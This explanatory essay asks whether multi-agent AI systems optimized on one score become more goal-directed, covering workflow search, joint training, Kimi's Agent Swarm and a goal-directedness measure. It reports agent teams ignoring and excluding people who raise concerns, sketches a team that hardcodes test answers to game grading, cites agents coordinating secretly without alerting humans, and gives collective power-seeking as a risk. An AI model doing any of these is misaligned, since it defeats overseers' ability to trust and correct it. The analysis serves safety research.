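# Measuring whether multi-agent AI systems become more goal-directed as they are optimized as a whole

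## What does it mean for a group of AI agents to act as one?

A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents whose combined work produces one result. Each agent is usually a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, that a developer has given a role, instructions and tools, such as a file editor or web search. Companies use these systems for software engineering, research, data analysis and customer service, where a group can split up a job that would take one agent too long. Developers of the first such systems wrote the roles and the rules for communication between agents by hand. Increasingly, they tune the whole system automatically, using a score for the final product.

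We don't yet know whether a group of AI agents tuned as a whole starts to behave like a single agent pursuing a single goal, and even defining that question takes care.

### A team of four

For example, a client might ask a team of four AI agents for a program that schedules deliveries. A manager agent splits the request into two tickets and sends one to each of two coders. Each coder writes half of the program. A reviewer reads both halves and either approves them or returns them with comments. The manager then joins the approved halves and delivers the program.

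This team is hypothetical, but Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built one much like it in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. In their version, a project manager splits a list of requirements into tickets, coding agents work on a shared codebase, and each coder needs another coder's approval before a piece counts as finished.

The workflow of such a team consists of the agents' roles, the prompt each agent starts from, the order in which the agents act, the routes their messages take, and the rule for combining their outputs. The workflow is separate from the agents' weights, the numbers inside a language model that training adjusts. A developer can improve the team by changing either.

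Suppose the developers run the team on two hundred requests and grade each delivered program by the share of tests it passes, without grading the manager's tickets or the reviewer's comments. They might then use workflow search, in which an automated procedure tries new workflows, such as one with a second reviewer or a reworded prompt for the manager, and keeps the ones that raise the average grade. Or they might use joint training, which adjusts the agents' weights to make whatever the whole team did in its better runs more likely. Both are forms of end-to-end optimization, because a score for the whole system's final result guides the changes. The developers also save the weights, prompts and workflow at intervals. Each saved state is a checkpoint, and a researcher can later run the first and tenth checkpoints on the same requests to see how the team has changed.

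Joint training of this kind is already done on a large scale. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a manager and up to eight specialists for 200 steps, gave every agent the same credit for the whole organization's reward, and compared checkpoints from across the run. All the agents are copies of one model with the same weights, and differ only in their instructions and in what they have read so far.

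### Four properties that come apart

Quite different changes in a team could raise its grade between the first checkpoint and the tenth, and everyday words such as "smarter" or "more focused" don't distinguish between them.

One is *capability*, meaning what the team can do at full effort, regardless of what it tends to do by default. If the developers replace the coders' model with one that can write in another programming language, the team can fulfil requests it couldn't before, even if it tries no harder and favours the same outcomes.

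*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which pursuit of a goal accounts for what a system does. Suppose the team can find out why its delivery schedules load slowly, and does so whenever a client insists, but otherwise the reviewer approves the first version that runs. The developers then change one line of the reviewer's prompt, and the team now keeps working until the program is fast. Its abilities are the same, but the goal of a fast program now explains much of its behavior, including new behavior such as extra timing runs, returned tickets and a late finish.

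*Collective coherence*, the property most easily confused with goal-directedness, is how consistently the system's joint behaviour fits one goal across runs and situations. Suppose the manager takes its priorities from whichever example comes first in its prompt, and the examples are in random order. In one run the whole team works for speed, with the coders cutting features and the reviewer rejecting slow code. In the next, the team works for short, readable code. Each run looks like the firm pursuit of a goal, but no one goal fits all of them across twenty runs. If the developers fix the order of the examples so that all twenty runs pursue speed, coherence rises. Goal-directedness does not, because the team pursues speed no more firmly than it did in the earlier runs that aimed for speed. Members can also pursue different goals within a run. If one coder works single-mindedly for speed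 and the other for readability, and the combined program is neither fast nor readable, the members are strongly goal-directed but the team is not.

Whether people want the goal is a separate question, which the AI safety literature discusses as alignment. Suppose the coders can read the tests. The team might write code that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected answers. Such a team could be as skilled, persistent and consistent as one that writes real schedulers, but the client would get a program that doesn't schedule anything. High coherence is not a fault in itself, since a team that steadily pursues working software is what the client is paying for.

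Measurements on real systems support at least part of this separation. Across 12 tasks, Shen and colleagues compared Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1 working alone with the same model working as an organization. The organizations did better on the business goals but followed Anthropic's published behaviour specification for the model less closely. The transcripts suggest that this happened because agents with narrow sub-tasks lost sight of ethical constraints that a single agent, with the whole problem in view, reasoned about explicitly. In the consultancy tasks, other agents also ignored emails that raised concerns and then dropped the senders from the correspondence. This looks like a group that failed to think together rather than one with a bad goal of its own. Harmful output alone is therefore poor evidence that a multi-agent system has become one agent.

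The examples above are made up, so each changes only one property. Real changes usually affect more than one. A stronger model will often stay on task for longer as well, and researchers who record only the grade cannot tell the two effects apart.

### When a group counts as an agent

Someone might object that only the four agents pursue anything, and that the team's goal is a figure of speech. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly in relation to human groups. Many of their accounts set demanding conditions for a group to count as an agent, such as shared intentions or members who have beliefs about each other's minds.

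*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) takes a less demanding, behavioural view, in which a group counts as an agent when we can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal. People often reason this way about countries and companies. The group doesn't need a leader, as with a school of fish evading a predator, and its members can want different things, as buyers and sellers in a market do.

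An observer who has concluded that the coding team is after fast programs should be able to predict what it will do when something changes. For example, the observer should predict that the team will replace a slow software library supplied by the client, and that if one coder drops out, the manager will reassign the speed-critical ticket first. Predictions about changed circumstances matter most because pursuing a goal means acting differently when a different act would serve it. If these predictions keep coming true, the description is justified, even if none of the four agents' prompts mentions speed.

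A whole can have a goal that none of its parts has. One example is the *actor-critic* design, a standard algorithm in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. The critic predicts how much reward each possible action will bring, and it aims only to predict accurately. The actor chooses actions, aiming only for a high prediction from the critic. Neither part aims at the reward itself, yet once the critic's predictions are good, the pair picks the action that brings the most reward. An observer who models the pair as a single reward-seeker will therefore predict its choice correctly. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this simpler description is faithful for the single-step version of the design.

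The obvious weakness of the behavioural view is that any behaviour fits some goal. If every outcome satisfies a goal equally well, then whatever the team does is the best it could have done. Such a goal fits all of the team's behaviour and never makes a false prediction, but as Jørgensen and colleagues point out, it makes no useful prediction either, because it rules nothing out. A goal helps explain the team's behaviour only if the team could do something that would be evidence against it having that goal. For example, shipping a slow program when a fast one was ready would be evidence against the goal of speed.

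*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) takes much the same view of goals and divides emergent agency into emergent capabilities and emergent goals. It calls behaviour emergent when a whole made of interacting parts exhibits it and no part does so alone. Its example is a termite colony. The colony can build a mound and a single termite cannot, so mound-building is an emergent capability. It is also an emergent goal, because it would be odd to model a single termite as having that goal, but doing so for the colony predicts a great deal of what the colony does. A group can have either one without the other. A colony whose mounds kept collapsing, and which started again each time, would have the goal but lack the capability. Conversely, the four coding agents may produce a program that none of them could have written alone in the time available, and still show no steady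 aim as a team.

Hammond and colleagues give a hypothetical AI example, a set of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot's designers want it only to increase engagement or filter out content that users dislike, but together the bots might steadily shift users' political views. They call the whole subject speculative, and in 2025 they knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

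### The hypothesis, and what a test of it needs

The hypothesis is that optimizing a whole multi-agent system on one score makes its joint behaviour fit a single goal better. For the coding team, this implies that some single goal predicts the team's behaviour at the tenth checkpoint more accurately than any single goal predicts it at the first, over the same range of requests and circumstances.

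The hypothesis doesn't specify the goal, which might be working software, passing tests, or something that merely correlated with good grades while the developers were tuning the system. A rise in the grades wouldn't prove the hypothesis, because it could come from stronger coders or from a separate trick for each type of request, with no common goal.

The hypothesis could well be false. Zarov and colleagues had their agents play a stag hunt, in which each of eight players chooses between a small certain payoff and a larger one that requires at least six players to choose it. The share who chose the larger payoff fell from 98% to 56% during training, even though the players were copies of one model whose training rewarded them as a group. The game does not test the hypothesis directly, because each agent collects its own tokens, but it shows that rewarding a group does not automatically produce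 agents who count on one another.

If the hypothesis is true, a group could acquire a goal that no member holds, and tests of individual members would miss it. In the earlier example, where the coders can read the tests, the manager has been tuned to ask for whatever raises the pass rate. One coder adds a table of "common cases" for efficiency, and the reviewer checks that the tests pass. A safety tester who examined each agent separately might find nothing wrong, but the team would still cheat reliably. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes such joint behaviour as a property of the population, not of any participant. Hammond and colleagues complained in 2025 that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact.

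Some evidence suggests that testing agents individually is a poor guide to how the group behaves, though it concerns conduct rather than goals. When Shen and colleagues moved from Claude Opus 4.1 to the newer Opus 4.5, the ethical gap between the lone model and the organization nearly closed on the consultancy tasks and on a hospital treatment task. On a news recommendation task, the newer model behaved better both alone and in a team, but the gap did not narrow. With two of OpenAI's GPT models, the gap appeared in only some scenarios or not at all. Tests of the single models could not have shown how the gap would vary across models and tasks.

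AI agents have already coordinated in misconduct. In July 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated coordinated over an improvised message board, and none of them alerted a human. Zarov and colleagues modelled their oversight scenarios on this incident. But coordination alone doesn't show that the agents had a collective goal. That would take a separate analysis showing that one goal predicts what they did.

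To settle whether a group of agents acts as one, a study first needs a numerical measure of how well a single goal fits their joint behaviour. A goal that rules out no behaviour must not be able to raise the score. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) makes a related argument that distinguishing a genuine collective from a mere aggregate of agents requires a principled measure of synergy, which is the information about an outcome that several agents carry jointly and none carries alone.

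It also needs a comparison to show that any improvement in fit between two checkpoints came from optimizing the whole, and not from extra computation or better coders. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) sets a similar standard for performance. On a task with a single product, such as a program, it compares the team with one agent that has the team's entire computing budget, so that extra computation isn't counted as a benefit of teamwork.

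The last requirement is that a coherence score be linked to behaviour that matters. The score is useful for safety only to the extent that it helps forecast collective power-seeking, in which a system acquires resources, access or influence beyond what its task needs, whether or not any single agent aims at this. For example, the coding team would be seeking power if it took administrator rights over the client's servers to deliver a scheduling program, and kept them. Steady pursuit of fast delivery schedules on a benchmark is not a concern.

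## How is a multi-agent system optimized as a whole, and why might that make it more coherent?

Workflow search and joint training both start from a set of tasks, a way to run the team on them, and a score for the final product.

### Searching for a better workflow

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) represents a workflow as a set of nodes connected by edges. Each node is one call to a language model, with four settings: the model, the prompt, the temperature (how random the output is) and the format of the answer. The edges determine when each call runs and where its output goes. The paper's search program, also called AFlow, writes the edges as ordinary computer code because code can easily express loops and conditions, such as sending a program back to be rewritten if it fails a test.

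The search looks for the workflow with the highest score:

$$W^* = \arg\max_{W \in S} G(W, T)$$

Here $T$ is the task, $S$ is the set of workflows the search may consider, and $G$ is the grading rule, such as the share of maths problems solved. The search compares workflows only by their score under $G$, so a change that made a workflow less safe without reducing its number of correct answers would not lower its score.

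The search could in principle vary all four settings of every node, but to keep it manageable, AFlow fixes the model, temperature and format and varies only the prompts and the code. AFlow also has a small library of ready-made steps called operators. One collects and combines several answers, another reviews and revises an answer, and another runs tests on a program.

AFlow first sets aside a fifth of the problems for the search and reserves the rest for a final test. It runs a blank workflow five times on the search problems and keeps only those where the score varied most. In each round of the search, AFlow picks an earlier workflow as a parent. A separate language model, the optimizer, reads the parent's code, a record of previous changes to it and whether they helped, and logs of its right and wrong answers. The optimizer then writes one modification. AFlow runs the modified workflow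 five times on the search problems, averages the score, and adds the result to the parent's record. The search ends after 20 rounds, or sooner if the best scores stop improving, and AFlow returns the highest-scoring workflow.

The choice of parent is partly random. Among $n$ candidates, AFlow picks candidate $i$, with score $s_i$, with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{\lambda}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{e^{\alpha(s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_{j} e^{\alpha(s_j - s_{\max})}}$$

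where $s_{\max}$ is the best score so far, $\lambda$ is 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 0.4. If three candidates score 90, 88 and 80 out of 100, the probabilities are about 61%, 31% and 8%. The search therefore works mostly on its best designs but sometimes returns to a weak one. The blank workflow always stays among the candidates, so the search can also start afresh.

In one AFlow search on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, accuracy fell in round 5 after the optimizer added a reviewer that rewrote finished answers without reasoning about them. It fell again in round 14 after the optimizer added a step that restated each problem with too much emphasis on discounts. The best workflow came from other branches of the search. Across six benchmarks, AFlow's workflows averaged 80.3 with the model GPT-4o-mini, against 72.8 for a single call to the same model and 76.0 for the best hand-designed method.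 *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports that a 20-round search with the settings *AFlow* recommends cost about 44 US dollars and produced a Python script.

Newer methods change how the search proceeds. *HierFlow* (2026) divides it into two levels. The upper level breaks a task into subtasks, and the lower level runs a small tree search for each subtask and keeps the highest-scoring sub-workflow. *FlowScout* (2026) makes tool calls separate nodes and uses records of past tasks to guide the search. Other methods search without scoring the result. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a 2026 survey by a different Zhang, describes MAS-Zero, which refines its designs using a model's feedback on them. The argument about one score doesn't apply to such methods.

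### Training the agents on a shared reward

A common recipe for reinforcement learning with language models, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the rewards of several attempts at the same task. The simplest way to extend it to a team is to reward each run as a whole. If $R_k$ is the team's reward in run $k$, the advantage of that run is

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

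Suppose the coding team attempts the same request four times, and its programs earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes everything the agents wrote in the first and fourth runs more likely, and everything they wrote in the other two less likely.

Every agent in a run gets the same signal, regardless of what it contributed. If one coder introduced a bug in the first run and the reviewer caught it, training reinforces both the bug and the catch. If both coders wrote clean code in the second run but the manager combined it incorrectly, training discourages the clean code too. Over many runs these errors in assigning credit tend to cancel out, because bugs appear more often in failed runs than in successful ones, but this takes more runs as the team grows. As a rough illustration, suppose the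 reward is the sum of $n$ independent contributions, one per agent, with equal variance. The correlation between any one agent's contribution and the team's reward is then $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.5 for four agents and 0.1 for a hundred. An agent in the larger team would need about 25 times as many runs to learn the effect of its own work equally well.

Zhang's survey describes two related problems with credit assignment. The first, credit diffusion, is that the training signal weakens as a run contains more decisions. The survey gives no exact rate because it depends on the task. The second is that an agent that contributes almost nothing still receives the full team reward, so the reward gives it no incentive to improve.

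Dr. MAS, a method in the survey, addresses the instability of ordinary GRPO on teams by normalizing advantages separately for each agent. Other methods estimate how much a single action contributed to the reward. For example, a method might replace one reviewer's comment with a different one, let the run continue, and compare the rewards. Such comparisons need extra runs, which use a lot of compute when each run takes hours. They are hardest for the decision to create an agent, because a run in which the manager created a third coder contains no record of how the run would have gone without one.

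A developer can also avoid part of the problem by training fewer agents. Zhang distinguishes systems that train only the orchestrator, which assigns the work, from systems that train all the agents together and systems that compute separate advantages for each role. Training only the orchestrator is the cheapest and most common choice. Zarov and colleagues trained all the agents in *Avalon-M1*. Those agents shared weights, so each update changed the whole organization at once.

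### Kimi's Agent Swarm

The best-documented commercial example comes from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. In its Agent Swarm, an orchestrator decides whether a task is worth splitting, creates sub-agents, gives each a subtask and combines what they return. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), defines the orchestrator's reward as

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

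The term $r_{\text{perf}}$ measures the quality of the final result. Moonshot added $r_{\text{parallel}}$, a reward for creating sub-agents, because the orchestrator otherwise tended to do all the work itself. But an orchestrator can earn that reward by creating many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards subtasks that the sub-agents complete. Moonshot lowers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the final result.

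Moonshot also limits the length of a run, measured in critical steps. For each stage, it adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes one step and three sub-agents take 10, 10 and 40, the stage counts as 41 critical steps, even though the agents took 61 in total. Adding an idle sub-agent would not change this number, but splitting the 40-step subtask into two halves of 20 would reduce it to 21, so the limit favours useful division of labour.

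In Agent Swarm, only the orchestrator learns. The sub-agents run on fixed checkpoints from earlier in the model's training, and the training procedure treats their answers as observations for the orchestrator, like the contents of a web page. Moonshot's report gives two reasons for this design: training all the agents together is unstable, and credit is hard to assign because a correct final answer doesn't prove that every sub-agent did its job. Agent Swarm still counts as joint training because a reward for the whole system's result changes the orchestrator's weights. But this training affects the sub-agents only by changing how many there are and what the orchestrator asks of them.

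Kimi said in its K2.5 launch post that the swarm could use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls. Its *Agent Swarm* page now advertises up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. Zhang's survey treats these larger figures, which came with the later K2.6 model, as a description of the product, not as evidence that Moonshot trained a team of that size. Moonshot reports that on broad information-search tasks, the K2.5 swarm reached 79.0% accuracy, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and ran up to 4.5 times faster.

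Accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together during training. This does not by itself show that the agents learned to work together, because an orchestrator can run many agents at once without organizing them well. *SwarmBench* (2026) measured both the average number of sub-agents working at the same time and the time this saved. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once on average, but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

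### What the training reaches

According to Zhang, an orchestrator makes five decisions: when to create sub-agents, whom to give a subtask, what the agents tell one another, how to combine their results, and when to stop. Zhang searched a collection of 84 works, complete to 4 May 2026, for methods that train each of these. Moonshot's system learns when to create sub-agents. Puppeteer learns whom to delegate to, while its sub-agents stay frozen. Agent Q-Mix learns which agents should communicate with each other, and M-GRPO trains a main agent to continue the work from its sub-agents' summaries.

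Zhang found no method that trains the decision to stop. Instead, the systems stop when an outside check confirms the answer or when they reach a fixed number of steps. Persistence is one of the more natural signs that a team has a goal, but if a step limit ends every run, the length of a run reflects only the limit the developer set and isn't evidence of the team's goals.

A single score may also combine several goals. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) trains its orchestrator, ParaManager, on the sum of four terms, which reward a correct answer, the required output format, parallel and varied use of tools, and efficiency. A system trained on such a sum might consistently pursue the correct answer across runs, or it might consistently compromise between the terms by making parallel calls that the task doesn't need.

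### Why one score might produce one aim

The case for the hypothesis is an inference from how these methods work, and no experiment has yet confirmed it. Suppose the reviewer in the coding team rejects slow code while the coders write for readability. Tickets go back and forth, the team runs out of time, and the grade drops. If a workflow search tries a prompt telling the coders to write fast code, the grade will rise and the search will keep the prompt. Joint training will have a similar effect by reinforcing the runs in which the coders happened to write fast code. Both methods remove the conflict because it lowers the grade, without anyone having to notice it.

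After many rounds of this, the surviving prompts, habits and message routes have little in common except that together they raise the score. An observer who knows how the team is scored should be able to predict a good deal about it, including which tickets it will return and what it will do with spare time. On the behavioural view of agency, having a goal means being predictable in this way.

The argument is stronger when the tasks are varied. A team that builds only delivery schedulers can do well with a fixed list of tricks. If it must also build games, websites and accounting tools, a separate list for each is hard to find, while a general habit of working out what will count as success and pursuing it helps with all of them. The argument therefore supports the hypothesis more strongly for a system like Agent Swarm, which Moonshot trains on several kinds of search and on long documents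 and large downloads, than for AFlow, which searches on one benchmark at a time.

Selecting a system for a high score does not guarantee that it will pursue one, which is the weak step in the argument. For example, a workflow search might find that running a profiler, a tool that shows which lines of a program are slow, raises the grade, and write it into the script. The team would then produce fast programs on every benchmark task. But if a client's server had no profiler, the script would skip that step, and the team would deliver a slow program that it could easily have fixed by hand. The optimization selected the team for speed, but the team did not adjust its behaviour to achieve it. Zhang and colleagues draw a related distinction between workflows, which follow predefined steps, and autonomous agents, which decide what to do as they go. AFlow produces workflows, so they can adapt only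 through the language models inside their nodes or through conditions that the optimizer happened to write. An orchestrator that chooses its sub-agents afresh for each task can adjust much more.

### Why it might not

Even a perfectly optimized team need not be coherent, because optimization doesn't remove differences in behavior that leave the score unchanged. If all four runs of the coding team earn a reward of 1, each reward equals the mean, so no run gets an advantage. The team might have passed the tests in one run by aiming for speed and in another by aiming for short code, and training would favor neither aim. The team can keep switching between them indefinitely, provided both pass the tests. This objection seems stronger than the more familiar one about noisy credit, because no amount of extra training overcomes it.

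Noisy credit assignment is still a serious obstacle for large teams. When the team reward is a poor measure of any one agent's work, agents can keep habits that don't help, or that help only because another agent compensates for them. The team might then score well because its agents make up for many of one another's flaws. Differences between runs can also grow as the runs get longer, whatever the reward favours.

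Specialization can make a team more coherent or less. A team whose members each do one thing well can be highly coherent, but a specialist needs to know only what its own part requires. For example, a reviewer that has learned to reject long functions serves the goal of readable code as long as shorter functions are easier to read. If an unusual request makes a long function the more readable choice, the reviewer will still reject it, and the team's behaviour will fit the shared goal less well just when an observer most needs to predict it. Methods that reward each role by its own standard, or that search separately for the best way to do each subtask, as *HierFlow* does, seem likely to increase this risk. In the organizations that Shen and colleagues studied, agents with narrow subtasks lost sight of ethical constraints, which suggests that the risk is real.

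Some parts of the team never change. AFlow leaves every model as it was, and Moonshot freezes every sub-agent, so the optimization has to work around whatever tendencies these parts already have. Zhang and colleagues found that a workflow can depend on the model it was optimized for. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 87.0 with a single call and 94.7 with a workflow that AFlow had found for it. With a workflow found for a different model, DeepSeek-V2.5, it lost about half of that gain and scored 90.8, which is less than it achieved with simple hand-designed voting. DeepSeek-V2.5 lost little from the opposite swap, scoring 93.9 with GPT-4o-mini's workflow and 94.7 with its own. These scores measure performance, but they make it plausible that a team would also lose some of its coherence if a developer replaced one of its models. A team with frozen parts can still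 be coherent, just as a good manager can get a single coherent product out of employees who never change their habits by choosing whom to ask and what to ask for.

Optimization may also give the system an aim that holds only on the benchmark. The change that restated problems with an emphasis on discounts came from a search on arithmetic exercises, where discounts are common. It lowered the score, and AFlow built on something else. AFlow would have kept a change equally tied to those exercises if it had raised the score. Zhang and colleagues test the final workflows on problems that the search never used, but those problems come from the same benchmark. A team of agents could be consistent across all of them and still have no steady aim on other kinds of tasks.

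Finally, a team can become more coherent because one agent takes over nearly all the work. Moonshot had to reward the creation of sub-agents because its orchestrator drifted towards doing everything alone, and Zhang describes a similar collapse in which an orchestrator sends nearly every subtask to one slightly better sub-agent. Measured collective coherence would probably rise in both cases, because it is easier to describe one agent with a single goal than several. Researchers who measure coherence during training therefore need to record how many agents contribute to each result.

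### What to expect from each method, and where to measure it

If workflow search makes a team more coherent, coherence should rise in jumps, because each round changes a single prompt or step. The gain should also disappear when a researcher tests the same models outside the workflow, since the models themselves haven't changed. But some gains in consistency would be nearly automatic, because AFlow often selects steps that combine several answers. On GSM8K it created such a step even without the ready-made operators. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. Two separate runs then give the same answer 58% of the time. If each run takes the majority of three independent answers, it is correct about 78% of the time, and two runs agree about 66% of the time. The voting makes the system more consistent without changing what it pursues. A more telling sign of goal-directedness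 would be a workflow that reaches the same end by a different path when something blocks the usual one.

Joint training changes the models themselves, so coherence should rise more gradually, and some of the increase should persist under a new prompt or team arrangement. If credit diffusion is the main obstacle, coherence should rise more slowly in large teams and long runs, and faster with methods that estimate each agent's own contribution. If the main obstacle is that runs with different aims can earn the same score, better credit assignment will make little difference, and coherence should rise only on tasks where different aims earn different rewards. A researcher could test this by building two sets of tasks, one in which fast code and short code both pass, and one in which only fast code does.

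While $\lambda_1$ is above zero, training rewards Agent Swarm's orchestrator for creating sub-agents whether or not they help, so an early rise in parallel work reveals little about its aims. Once $\lambda_1$ reaches zero, an orchestrator that pursues good results should create sub-agents only when the task calls for them. Moonshot's published curves show parallel work rising throughout, but Moonshot has not disclosed when the weights reached zero, so we can't tell from the curves whether the orchestrator behaves this way.

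Each method leaves different records to measure. AFlow produces one workflow per round, as code, with its score and its parent, so a researcher can rerun every step from the blank template to the highest-scoring workflow as long as the original models remain available. A lower-scoring workflow from another branch may contain as many modifications as the highest-scoring one, and comparing the two would help separate the effect of a higher score from the effect of a more elaborate arrangement.

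During joint training, developers can save the weights at whatever intervals they choose. To measure how the team's coherence changes between those points, a researcher also needs a record of its prompts, its tools and the exact version of each frozen agent, because these affect its behaviour too. For example, Moonshot first trained its orchestrator with small sub-agents and later replaced them with larger ones. A jump in coherence after the switch could come entirely from the better sub-agents, and a researcher with only the orchestrator's weights could not tell. Outsiders cannot measure a trend from the K2.5 model Moonshot has released, because it is a single checkpoint from the end of training.

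## Does a single goal predict what the whole system does?

Suppose a researcher has one checkpoint of the coding team and a hypothesis about its goal, such as fast programs. The researcher can test the hypothesis by using it to predict the team's decisions and comparing those predictions with random guesses. If the predictions are much better, the goal accounts for much of what the team does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a formula called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's version of the behavioural view of agency.

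### Scoring a single decision

Take the reviewer, and suppose it can only approve a program or return it. If its goal is fast programs, it should approve the fast ones and return the slow ones. A reviewer can pursue that goal and still make mistakes, so it would be too strict to predict perfect choices. MEG instead uses a family of noisily rational policies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and in situation $o$ a noisily rational policy takes action $a$ with probability

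$$\pi_\beta(a \mid o) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a,o)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(a',o)}}$$

Here $Q(a,o)$ is the average value, under the goal, of what follows action $a$. The number $\beta$ sets how rational the policy is. At $\beta = 0$, the policy picks actions at random. As $\beta$ grows, it picks better actions more often and makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, and in the limit it always picks the best action. For each achievable level of success, the family contains the most random policy that reaches it. The predictions therefore assume nothing about the reviewer except its goal and how well it serves that goal.

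The score is the improvement over uniform guessing, using whichever $\beta$ predicts best:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\left(\log_2 \pi_\beta(a_t \mid o_t) - \log_2 \frac{1}{k_t}\right)\right]$$

$U$ is the candidate goal, written as a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome. $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $k_t$ is the number of options at decision $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is an average over what the system does. A prediction scores high when it gives a high probability to the action the system takes. The last term subtracts the score of a guess that gives every option the same probability.

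Suppose the reviewer takes the action that is best for speed 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy in the family also gives that action a probability of 0.8. Its average score is $0.8\log_2 0.8 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 = -0.722$, against −1 for guessing at random between two options, so the reviewer scores 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. At 95% it scores 0.714 bits, and at 100% it scores 1 bit. Going from 80% to 95% adds more to the score than going from 50% to 80%. MacDermott and colleagues calculate the 80% case for a mouse that moves towards a piece of cheese and get 0.19, which is the same quantity in natural logarithms. A reviewer might choose the best action less than 100% of the time because it can't tell which programs are fast, so the score partly reflects capability.

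Purely random behaviour scores zero, and so does any system with respect to a goal it cannot influence. Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged. Less intuitively, $\beta$ may be negative, so a reviewer that approves slow programs and returns fast ones 80% of the time also scores 0.278 for the goal of speed. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such a consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident. They add that anyone who dislikes it can negate the score of every system that does worse than chance.

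### Scoring a whole team

The formula sums over decisions, which don't all have to come from one agent. A researcher can treat everything the four agents do as the output of one policy and measure how well a single goal predicts it. This can reveal a goal that no agent shows alone. Suppose the first coder picks one of two software libraries at random. The second coder sees the choice and picks the same one, because the two halves of the program work together only if they share a library. If the researcher scores each coder's picks separately, both look random and score zero. Under the goal of a compatible program, the pair scores one bit, because once the first coder has picked, the goal predicts the second pick exactly.

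A decision among $k$ options can contribute at most $\log_2 k$ bits, so a system's maximum score is the sum of these amounts over all its decisions. This maximum grows with every added agent and every added choice. MacDermott and colleagues consider this natural because a larger problem gives more opportunity to see evidence of a goal. But it means that raw scores can't be used to compare workflows of different sizes. If ten agents each make one two-way choice and each takes the favoured action 80% of the time, the system scores 2.78 bits. Two agents that each do so 95% of the time score only 1.43 bits. A workflow search that only added agents would therefore seem to create goal-directedness.

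Dividing by the maximum removes this effect:

$$\text{normalized MEG} = \frac{\text{MEG}_U(\pi)}{\sum_t \log_2 k_t}$$

The ten agents now score 0.278 and the pair 0.714, assuming that every choice matters equally to the goal. A smaller problem is that normalizing lowers the score when the search adds a choice that doesn't affect speed. If it adds an agent that picks one of eight names for the finished program, the maximum rises by three bits but the team's score for speed, in bits, stays the same. A team of four that scored 1.11 bits out of 4 would then score 1.11 out of 7, and fall from 0.28 to 0.16 without pursuing speed any less. A fairer method uses the same list of decision points for every workflow, such as which library to use or whether to return a program, and counts only those where the options lead to different results.

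Real agents can write too many different messages to treat each one as a separate action, so a researcher first has to sort messages into a few kinds of action. The researcher also needs values of $Q$ for actions the team did not take, and can estimate them by repeatedly restoring a run at the moment of decision, forcing a different action and letting the run continue. The simple form of the noisily rational family is also guaranteed only for Markov decision processes, in which the decision-maker sees everything relevant about the current state. A reviewer agent that hasn't read the manager's messages lacks some of that information. The score would therefore be an approximation for a team of language models, and MacDermott and colleagues have so far computed it only for small grid worlds.

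Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that the approach works for more than one agent. They put two mice in the grid, each able to smell the cheese and watch the other. What one mouse should do depends on what it expects the other to do, and the reverse is also true. The computation needed to resolve this circularity grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious difficulty for predicting two rivals, but it matters less for deciding whether a team acts as one. For that, the researcher can test whether a single goal predicts the mice's joint moves, without modeling what each mouse thinks about the other. If the mice are competing, a single goal will predict badly, and the low score will be correct. The amount of computation is still a problem, though, because four agents with five options each have 625 possible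 joint actions, and ten such agents have nearly ten million.

### A goal for every history

So far the researcher has started with a goal in mind. A researcher who instead searches for a goal that fits the system's behavior will always find one. Katja Grace sets out this objection, which she takes from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). Whatever an agent has done, some utility function ranks exactly that history above every other. For example, a reviewer that returned a slow program on Monday and approved one on Tuesday acted optimally if its goal was to return one on Monday and approve one on Tuesday.

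Grace accepts the logic but still expects systems that become more consistent to become more goal-directed. She thinks such a system will probably resemble its earlier self with fewer conflicts, rather than end up with a bizarre goal that happens to fit its history. She compares this to a company that cycles through three chief executives who disagree about everything. Even if none of them sabotages the others, the company wastes effort introducing policies and dropping them, and it would move further in some direction if it kept any one of the three. The same reasoning supports the hypothesis about optimized teams, but Grace offers it only as a plausible tendency of unknown strength, and only for systems that already have something like preferences. Her argument does not help a researcher distinguish a real goal from one fitted after the fact.

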